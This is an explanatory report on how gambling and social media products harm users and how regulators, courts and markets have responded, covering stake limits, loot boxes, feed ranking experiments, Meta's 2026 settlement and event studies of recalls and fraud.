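Britain cut the maximum stake on betting-shop roulette machines from £100 to £2 in April 2019. That July, the bookmaker William Hill announced that it planned to close about 700 shops and blamed the new limit. If so many shops could not stay open without stakes above £2, the business had depended on customers losing heavily and fast. But the closures do not show how many people escaped harm, because a determined player could still lose £288 an hour on the same machines' slot games, and others could bet online, where slot games had no legal stake limit until 2025.

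The Productivity Commission thought Australia's reduction of the maximum bet from $10 to $5 was too weak. It recommended $1, which it expected to affect problem gamblers a great deal and other players very little. Allowing players to insert only $20 at a time would give someone betting $10 every four seconds a short break about every 80 seconds.

It also proposed letting players set binding limits on their losses, which would help people whose present bias leads them to break their own resolutions. Existing trials relied on loyalty cards, so a player who reached her limit could remove the card and keep playing. A limit that applied to every machine and venue would prevent this.

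### The Belgian ban and recent enforcement

Belgium's gambling regulator declared in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a licence. Nintendo, Electronic Arts and Valve stopped selling them there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), the legal researcher Leon Xiao found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 still took money for random rewards. The share was about 80% among games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

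Belgium's regulator lacked the money to enforce the ban on loot boxes, and companies that obeyed it gave up income that their competitors kept. *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) reports that the country's justice minister accepted the results. Xiao advised other countries against a blanket ban and suggested they consider less restrictive rules. His study shows that an unenforced ban had little effect on the most profitable games, but not what an enforced ban would have achieved.

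American authorities have instead pursued individual companies. In January 2025 the maker of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million to settle an FTC case and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

In February 2026 New York's attorney general sued Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike, for promoting illegal gambling. According to AP's *New York sues Counter-Strike game developer saying ‘loot boxes’ promote gambling* (2026), she asked for restitution to users and a fine of three times Valve's profits from loot boxes. Earlier private lawsuits had mostly failed. One court dismissed a claim against the game company Supercell partly because the players had received what they paid for, a box with random contents. New York argues that Valve's prizes have monetary value because players can sell them, and says one sold for more than $1 million.

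New York has also acted against gambling websites. Madore (2026), in *Attorney General Letitia James says VGW to pay $8M*, reported in September that VGW, the owner of LuckyLand Slots, would pay $8 million for breaking the state's wagering laws. Customers who ask will get back the value of the "sweeps coins" in their accounts.

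## Experiments on social media use

Gambling companies earn money when their customers lose it, so spending data can show who bears the cost. Most people pay nothing to use social media, because the platforms sell users' attention to advertisers, so researchers cannot look for the harm in bank records. They have instead paid people to give up a platform or use it less, and compared them with similar people who carried on.

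### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform has far more posts than anyone could read. A guide to feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes three stages that the major platforms share. The platform first picks posts a user might see, from accounts she follows and from strangers. A model then scores each post. Finally, the platform sorts the posts roughly by score, spaces out those from the same person and adds advertisements.

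The score is mainly the model's prediction of engagement, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together Facebook's formula, partly from leaked documents. Facebook estimated the chance that a user would like, reshare or comment on a post, multiplied each chance by a weight, and added up the results. It then adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting. In 2018 a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook cut that weight to 1.5 in 2020, after learning that widely shared posts were more likely to contain misinformation.

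Suppose a simpler feed gives a predicted click 1 point and a predicted comment 10, and has three posts to show a woman. The last column gives her rating of each post the next day, from −2 (she wishes she had never seen it) to 2 (she is very glad she did).

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Score | Her rating the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers arguing about parenting | 30% | 5% | 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 | −1 |
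| A friend's new flat | 20% | 2% | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 1 |
| Evening classes nearby | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 2 |

A social media feed can put an argument at the top even though the user would have put it last. If she clicks on it and regrets it, the platform records only the click. Some platforms survey a few of their users, but they have data on clicks and viewing times for every post.

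A user could try to train her feed by ignoring posts that contain arguments. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out mathematically when this succeeds. Suppose the feed maximises the minutes she spends, an argument holds her for 10 minutes once she opens it, and a friend's photos hold her for 4. If she always opens the photos, showing them keeps her longer on average only if she opens fewer than 40% of the arguments. She gives up a little enjoyment each time she ignores an argument, in return for a better feed later, so the method works only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali also shows that a button for signalling disinterest would make it much easier to train the feed, even if pressing the button took some effort.

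Platforms correct some of these failures. They test changes on random groups of users and can see within days if people stop opening the app. YouTube used to rank videos by clicks, which encouraged misleading thumbnails, and switched to watch time in 2012. Slower effects are harder to detect. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year, and Narayanan notes that most tests cannot run nearly that long.

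### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a study from the autumn of 2018. The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The 61% who would accept less than $102 entered the main experiment, and the researchers paid a random selection of them to stay off Facebook until just after the midterm elections.

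Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Their self-reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 54th percentile. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, put this at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as individual therapy. They also cite a later experiment in which five extra weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved a related measure by about 0.05 standard deviations.

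After the four weeks, people who had left Facebook kept using it less than the comparison group did. They also wanted up to 14% less money to leave again. Some of them had apparently overestimated how much they would miss it, so the price people name while using a platform may exaggerate its value to them. But a 14% drop still leaves most of that value, and the experiment excluded people who had named the highest prices.

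### Self-control and habit

A person can value Facebook and still use it more than she would like. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in a 2020 experiment, published in full in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 40% said they wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% did not want to change it.

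The researchers offered one random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group was still spending 12 minutes a day less on social media than the others, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Habits are not necessarily harmful, since people also form them when they learn an instrument.

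Another random group could set daily time limits for each app, which the phone then enforced. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. The theory of present bias predicts this behavior, as it does smokers' efforts to restrict their own future choices.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed less than half of that. Their effect is a more direct measure of self-control problems, but probably an incomplete one, because some participants could override their limits immediately and others never set any. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective. Most major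 platforms and phones offer time limits, but few people use them, partly because they are hard to find in the settings.

Self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes a day, but the effect was less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% therefore accounted for at least 27% of the unwanted minutes. This is a large share, but overuse seems to be spread more evenly than losses on gambling machines.

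Allcott and colleagues also estimate that the overuse costs each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of the total benefit that users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, people gain much more from having social media than they lose by overusing it.

### Collective traps

Those estimates of the benefit come largely from asking people how much they would want to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. Someone may demand a high price because she enjoys Instagram, or because she would miss invitations that her friends send only there. In the second case, she might be better off if Instagram did not exist. Economists call a product a *collective trap* if people use it because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had it.

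Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students two questions about TikTok and Instagram. How much would they want for deactivating their own account for four weeks while other students kept theirs? And how much would they pay, or want to be paid, if all the participating students at their university had to deactivate together? The students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could affect what happened to their accounts and how much they were paid. These are the average amounts from Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft:

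| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave, herself included | $28 | $10 |
| What a student without an account would pay for everyone else to leave | $67 | $39 |

Compared with the present situation, a TikTok user who leaves alone is $59 worse off, but she is $28 better off if everybody leaves, so each user stays. The usual measure of consumer benefit would count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok, although much of it reflects the harm of being left out, which occurs only because others are on TikTok. In the draft, an estimated 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. In the published version, the overall benefit is positive on the usual measure but negative once the effects on non-users are included.

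The second question is harder to answer than the first. A student knows what a weekend without Instagram is like, but she has never been on a campus where nobody uses it. She may also use her answer to express disapproval of the company. The researchers studied only students, whose friends mostly live nearby and use the same few apps. The results are better evidence that such traps exist than of how many users worldwide are in one.

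Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time, so researchers can study what happens when a whole campus changes at once. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is close in size to the effect of staying off Facebook for four weeks, though Facebook then had no ranked feed of the modern kind.

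A platform could not discover a collective trap through its usual tests. If TikTok took the app away from a thousand randomly chosen students, they would miss their friends who were still on it and ask for it back.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the top ten from Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all their tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like these.

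Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more tweets that attacked the other political side. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although they rated its tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Predicted engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what users want in general, but a poor guide to which political tweets they want. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer, which gave the company a reason to keep it regardless of what users thought of the political tweets.

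Milli and colleagues also rearranged each person's tweets by their own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome. Even so, a feed based on what people choose on reflection may not be good for anyone else.

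During the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics run a larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users, and gave a random selection of them a chronological feed for three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Milli and colleagues point out that such an experiment cannot capture changes in what people post. Politicians and publishers were still writing for an audience that mostly had ranked feeds, so they had no reason to tone down their posts.

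*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared the feed of X, formerly Twitter, with its users' values. The researchers used the AI model GPT-4o to score posts from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values from a well-known psychological theory, including caring, tradition and hedonism. In one experiment, 47 users set a slider for each value, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The researchers multiplied each post's value scores by the user's slider settings, added up the results and re-ranked the user's feed by the total.

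Across 188 feeds, the correlation between X's own ranking and the ranking based on users' settings averaged 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, two posts appeared in the same order in both rankings about 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. The strongest values in X's ranking were hedonism and stimulation. Users' settings gave the largest boost to posts about caring for other people and the wider world.

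The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against the feed than it seems, because the sliders took no account of topic, humour or the quality of the writing, and users might have loved a feed that had little in common with their settings. Participants in this experiment and a related one had to identify which feed matched their values, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test whether they would rather use that feed. All the posts had already passed through X's recommendation system, and there was no chronological feed for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the hedonism came from the ranking and how much from what people post. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate than a typical human rater on hedonism and stimulation, though it did as well or better on most other values.

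*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) comes closer to addressing the missing question. Young adults in the study found news feeds based on their stated preferences more satisfying and more socially appropriate, and they blamed platforms' incentives for the mismatch in existing feeds. But people may approve of such a feed in a study and still not want to read it every day. Researchers would need to let people use both feeds for months and then choose between them.

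### Small averages and the dispute over teenagers

The average effects on well-being are small, and some may come from the method. People who leave Facebook for an experiment know they have left, may guess what the researchers expect, and report their own mood. In the 2020 experiment on self-control, both the payments and the time limits reduced self-reported compulsive use, but neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

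A small average can also hide large effects on a few people. If four weeks off raised well-being by 0.9 standard deviations for one user in ten and did nothing for the others, the average would again be 0.09. The trials were also short, and a month may be enough to sleep better but not to replace a circle of friends or recover from years of poor sleep. The products have changed since 2020, especially with the spread of short videos, so the older figures may not apply to today's feeds.

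Most of these experiments studied adults, while much of the public debate is about teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and other critics replied that this figure combines social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. Among girls, they found a stronger link between heavy social media use and well-being. Both findings are correlations, so they can't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time on it.

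Allcott and colleagues say that they cannot draw direct conclusions about people under 18 from their data. They think teenagers may form habits more easily and notice them less, but may also gain more from entertainment and contact with friends. By May 2026 at least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools, and several recent studies suggest that such rules can improve pupils' well-being or grades. Those studies cover all phone use during the school day, so they are only indirect evidence about social media.

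### How social media does on the four tests

The answer to the first test, harm on balance, differs between users. The evidence is against net harm for a typical adult deciding alone whether to quit. She would probably feel slightly better without Facebook, but she would still want a substantial payment to leave, even after a period without it. The case for harm is stronger for the minority who spend more than 100 minutes a day on use they did not want, and for students who would pay to have TikTok disappear. But a person can spend those unwanted minutes and still be glad to have the app, and nobody has yet shown how many of the heaviest users would give it up for good.

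A few academics measured overuse of social media with an app and about 2,000 volunteers. The platforms could have measured it too, by running the same experiment on far more people. Their internal documents, which later became evidence in court, are relevant to what they actually knew.

Profitability is the easiest criterion to meet. Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024, four years after the results of the Facebook deactivation experiment appeared in print.

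It is less clear whether rivals were free to offer something better. TikTok, which launched in 2016, won an enormous audience without an existing network of friends, but its feed relied even more heavily on predicted engagement. Twitter users could switch to a chronological feed. Bluesky, a newer competitor, lets people choose their own ranking algorithm but has remained far smaller than TikTok. Users may have stayed with engagement ranking because they liked it, because it was the default or because their friends were there. Only the last reason would make social media a collective trap.

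## Court evidence and settlements over social media design

Some of Facebook's research on its users became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal began its "Facebook Files" series. The stories drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left the company. The company renamed itself Meta the next month. Lawsuits have since made many more of its documents public.

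### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and articles that people only watched or read. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The documents also show a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017 and staff hoped to reverse the decline.

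Facebook had no way to measure whether a conversation was meaningful, so it counted interactions. It gave long comments, which arguments attract, the same high weight as reshares. The Journal reported that a Polish political party had told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to shift its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook's own researchers wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. The company replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before it existed.

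One of the remedies employees proposed was to stop boosting posts that the model expected to be reshared in long chains. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but according to an employee's notes from 2020, Zuckerberg would not extend it to other subjects if doing so materially reduced interactions.

The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had once given the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and reduced the weight to zero only in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active on Facebook as before. Some of the harm had therefore lasted for years without increasing engagement.

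### What Meta knew about young users

The best-known slide in the Facebook Files, from 2019, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that most of those girls thought Instagram helped or made no difference. The survey also relied on girls' own judgments of what caused their feelings, which are weaker evidence than an experiment.

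Meta also ran an experiment, a 2020 study with the survey firm Nielsen called Project Mercury. According to a court filing that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Internally, it said negative news coverage had influenced people's answers, and it later called the method flawed. This objection has some merit, but it also applies to the academic experiments.

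Jurors in Los Angeles saw other documents in early 2026. One said that to "win big with teens" Meta must "bring them in as tweens", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. According to Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, Meta also allowed filters that alter a user's face despite concerns from employees and 18 experts.

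At a trial in Oakland that August, the states' lawyers accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting a "Take a Break" reminder that few teenagers used. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, testified that internal studies had found that young users had far more harmful experiences than the company admitted (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026).

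As in the tobacco cases, opposing lawyers chose most of these exhibits. The exhibits are better evidence of what the company knew than of how many users it harmed.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She said compulsive use had made her depressed and led her to hate her appearance. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Snap and TikTok settled before trial.

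On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent, knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and that of Google, YouTube's owner, was $1.8 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

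The companies argued that nobody had scientifically proved that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to records of abuse in Kaley's home and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. YouTube said her account showed only short daily use. Her lawyer replied that she often watched without logging in. Mosseri testified that use can be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive". Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product if they were having a bad experience. The experiments on self-control and collective traps offer two possible answers, but they don't prove that either applied to Kaley.

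The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley. In a California civil case, nine of twelve jurors must think this more likely than not. They did not have to decide whether the apps were the only cause of her troubles, or whether the apps harm teenagers in general.

A finding that an app harmed one person can be right even if the average teenager suffers no harm. Apps can also raise the rate of depression among teenagers without having harmed a particular plaintiff. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 light users become depressed and 150 of every 1,000 heavy users do, and that the apps cause the whole difference. Two-thirds of the depressed heavy users would then have become depressed anyway. The population figures would prove that the apps do harm, but a jury would still need a plaintiff's own history to judge whether they had harmed her. Kaley's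 case was also a *bellwether*, a test case chosen from thousands, so it is weak evidence of how common such harm is.

### New Mexico and the later test cases

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its apps and failing to protect children from sexual predators. That case overlaps with Kaley's but was not mainly about compulsive use. The total has since risen to $942 million, and Meta is contesting it.

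In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. The penalty is larger than Meta's settlement with 47 states over children's safety, so including it in a total for addictive design would badly inflate the figure.

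No other Los Angeles jury has heard a case like Kaley's. The next plaintiff due for trial settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped her claims against Meta. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., settled with Meta in October and with Snap on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and documents out of public view.

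Most settlement payments appear to be modest. Meta and TikTok settled confidentially with about a dozen young plaintiffs, mostly for $2 million to $2.5 million, according to *Το μυστικό των εκατομμυρίων της Meta και του TikTok*, To Thema Online's Greek summary of a Bloomberg report. At that price, a company might settle even a case it expected to win.

YouTube has agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims*. A majority of the districts must still accept the agreement.

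### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest agreement came on 26 August, the day after Mosseri testified in Oakland and before Zuckerberg was due to appear. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion over ten years. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal within hours. The total of about $18 billion in Meta's announcement (Meta, 2026) includes a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas. Florida is still suing, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026).

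The terms apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories. Some become stricter if competitors accept similar ones:

| Term | At the start | If competitors join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours, counting Facebook and Instagram together | One hour per app |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of these two commitments | Five years | Ten years |
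| Payments to the states | About $12 billion | About $5 billion more |

Only a parent can lift the time limit and the night block, and neither covers direct messages. Meta's wording of the stricter limit could still allow a teenager who uses both apps to spend two hours a day on them.

Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

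Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta does not personalise, and parents can require it, but the default feed is still ranked by engagement. Few people change a default, so the time limit is more promising than the feed option. The settlement also leaves endless scrolling in place. Hiding likes may achieve little. Facebook's own test found no change in users' overall well-being, according to a 2020 presentation in the Facebook Files.

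An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance with the settlement every year for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the auditor can inspect internal documents and raw data and take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. The reports appear to be confidential, so parents may never learn whether the limits work. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation.

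Courts might have struck down some of these terms if states had passed them as laws. A federal appeals court had already blocked a provision of a California law on like counts because of the constitutional protection of free speech. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the states used the threat of enormous damages to get around that protection. Meta had warned that its liability could reach $1.4 trillion.

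### The clauses that depend on rivals

Meta says it will release half of the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube adopts a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pays the states a matching $5.3 billion. The other half depends on TikTok doing the same. If both agreed, the states would receive $15.9 billion more, two-thirds of it from Meta's rivals. Keller calls the arrangement a "bounty" for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes that neither rival was a party to the case.

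Meta's explanation is that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". If so, a platform that protects teenagers loses their time and the resulting advertising revenue, while the teenagers get less protection than the limit was meant to provide. Rossini (2026) points out in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that similar rules for competitors would keep Meta from bearing the cost alone.

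Meta might even gain from these time limits. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers spent an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, 1.5 on TikTok and 1.9 on YouTube. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps therefore affects mainly its heavier users, but a one-hour limit on TikTok or YouTube would be below average daily use of either. A teenager who ran out of time on TikTok could switch to Instagram.

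The clauses are good evidence that Meta takes switching seriously, but weaker evidence that competition had kept it from acting earlier. Meta may have expected its rivals to refuse, which would let it keep both the $5.3 billion and the looser limits. Competition also cannot explain a delay in making changes that did not reduce engagement, such as removing the extra weight on angry reactions.

So far Meta's rivals have not adopted the full package. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller considers its product design promises weaker than Meta's. In November Connecticut's attorney general still listed TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube among the companies that "are next" (Schatz, *Connecticut AG*). That month nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for further legislation to protect minors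 online (Aaro, 2026, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

### The sums and the years of delay

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $17.1 billion in about 26 days. Rossini estimates that the settlement is roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the ten years.

Most of that revenue, however, does not come from American teenagers. Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram earned about $4 billion in a year from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. The full settlement averages $1.7 billion a year, or more than 40% of that figure. It is therefore large relative to the part of the business that the states complained about, but it does not threaten the company.

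The delay reduces the deterrent effect of the payments. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 but introduced accounts with automatic protections for teenagers only in 2024, according to Education Week's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Kids* (2026). The states began investigating in 2021, after years of internal research at Meta, and sued in 2023. In 2019, the year of the slide about body image, an executive who foresaw the guaranteed $12 billion, in ten equal payments from 2026, would have valued it at about $3.7 billion, using the yearly discount factor of 0.9 applied to payment protection insurance. That is less than one year of Instagram's estimated revenue from American teenagers.

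She would also have had to allow for the nearly 10,000 other lawsuits still open against the four companies. Bloomberg reported that damages could reach $400 billion if the plaintiffs win. In November a shareholder also sued Meta's leaders, alleging that they had put profit ahead of protecting young users (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*).

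## Products that buyers and investors punished

The argument from precedent relies on harmful products that kept selling. Other harmful products lost most of their customers within weeks, and many firms lost a large part of their market value on the day a fault became public. If such losses were typical, cigarettes and slot machines would be exceptions, and a developer that sold a misaligned AI system could expect heavy losses too. Economists have estimated these losses for hundreds of firms, mostly from share prices.

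### How an event study works

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a sudden fall after bad news shows what they think the news will cost. Shares also move with the wider market, so researchers first estimate what the share would have done without the news. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM),

where R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. Researchers estimate α and β from the share's past behaviour, typically over about a year. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market.

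Suppose a toy maker worth £2 billion recalls a dangerous toy. Over three days its shares fall 7% while the market falls 1%. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the shares should have fallen 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −5.8%, a loss of £116 million. If the recall costs £30 million and investors expect £26 million in fines and damages, £60 million of the loss remains. Economists usually call this lost reputation, meaning future profit the firm loses because customers, lenders and suppliers trust it less.

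The estimate of lost reputation depends heavily on the damages investors expect courts to award. If they expected £86 million, the estimate would be zero. Leaks also distort the result. If investors had already thought a recall 40% likely, the announcement would lower the company's market value by only the other 60% of the loss, about £70 million.

One firm's share price is also too erratic to be strong evidence. If this share typically moves 2% a day for reasons specific to the firm, it would typically move 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, over three days. A fall of at least 5.8% would then happen by chance about once in twenty such periods. Researchers therefore study many firms at once, because the average across 40 similar firms typically moves only about 0.55% by chance.

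### Recalls

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) is the best-known evidence that markets punish defective products. It found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of American drug and car recalls, roughly twelve times as much in one estimate. Competitors' shares also fell, so investors seemed to expect some of the damage to spread across the industry.

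The result for cars did not hold up well when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected problems in the data. They found little evidence that recalls significantly reduced the value of the manufacturer or its competitors. Barber and Darrough (1996), using later data, did find a significant fall in value.

Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 major recalls by American carmakers for which they could find no earlier warning in the Wall Street Journal. On average, share prices fell but recovered most of the loss about a week later. The lasting losses were mostly at Chrysler, which was in financial trouble, and in 1977 and 1978, when the federal safety agency was vigorously forcing recalls. This suggests that investors feared the regulator more than they feared losing customers.

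Bromiley and Marcus also doubted that managers notice a loss that shows up only as an average across dozens of recalls. They recount that one of Ford's financial officers saw the share price fall on the day a court acquitted the company over its Pinto car, and rise after the company announced a quarterly loss. He concluded that the market's reactions were unreliable.

Even a manager who knows the average loss may decide that a defect is worth the risk. If leaving out a part saves $100 million and a recall would cost shareholders $400 million, leaving it out pays whenever the chance of a recall is below 25%.

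Investors punish companies more for more dangerous faults. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* describes research in which meat companies' shares fell by an average of 0.63% within five days of a recall, and by 1.15% if the meat was a health hazard. But in Food Safety News' *Study* (2015), one of the researchers pointed out that share prices do not reflect public costs such as illness. A company loses value only to the extent that investors expect it to pay those costs or lose business because of them.

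The threat of shareholder lawsuits may also affect whether a company admits a fault. Some American states passed laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) reports that, in a study of more than 30 years of data, recalls became substantially less likely at firms covered by these laws. This is probably because managers left more faulty products on sale, since it is hard to see why weaker legal pressure would make products safer.

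### Air crashes

When a plane crashes, the public quickly learns what happened and which airline was involved. Mitchell and Maloney reported in 1989 that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes that were its fault, such as those caused by pilot error, but not after crashes for which it was blameless. Higher insurance premiums explained only part of the fall. Investors seemed to distinguish bad management from bad luck, as Klein and Leffler's reputation model requires.

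Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), however, found that a fatal accident cost an American airline only about 1% of its market value on average, much less than the accident cost society. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline in the years when the government controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs after those controls ended. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found better evidence that passengers switched airlines. After a crash, the shares of competitors that flew many of the same routes as the airline involved did better than the shares of those that flew few of them.

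### Fraud against investors

The largest estimated penalties are for false accounts. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 federal enforcement actions begun between 1978 and 2002 against American firms for financial misreporting. The firms' shares fell by an average of 25% on the day the first sign of trouble became public. For firms with full data, the abnormal returns on all days with related news added up to an average loss of 38%.

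Some of that loss was a correction, because the false accounts had made the shares too expensive. Karpoff and colleagues therefore divided it into three parts. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value:

| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Return to the value the shares would have had with honest accounts | $1.00 |
| Expected fines and legal settlements | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | $2.71 |

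Firms thus lost more than seven times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. The reputational loss was larger at firms that relied more on customers' and suppliers' trust in unwritten promises, as Klein and Leffler's model predicts.

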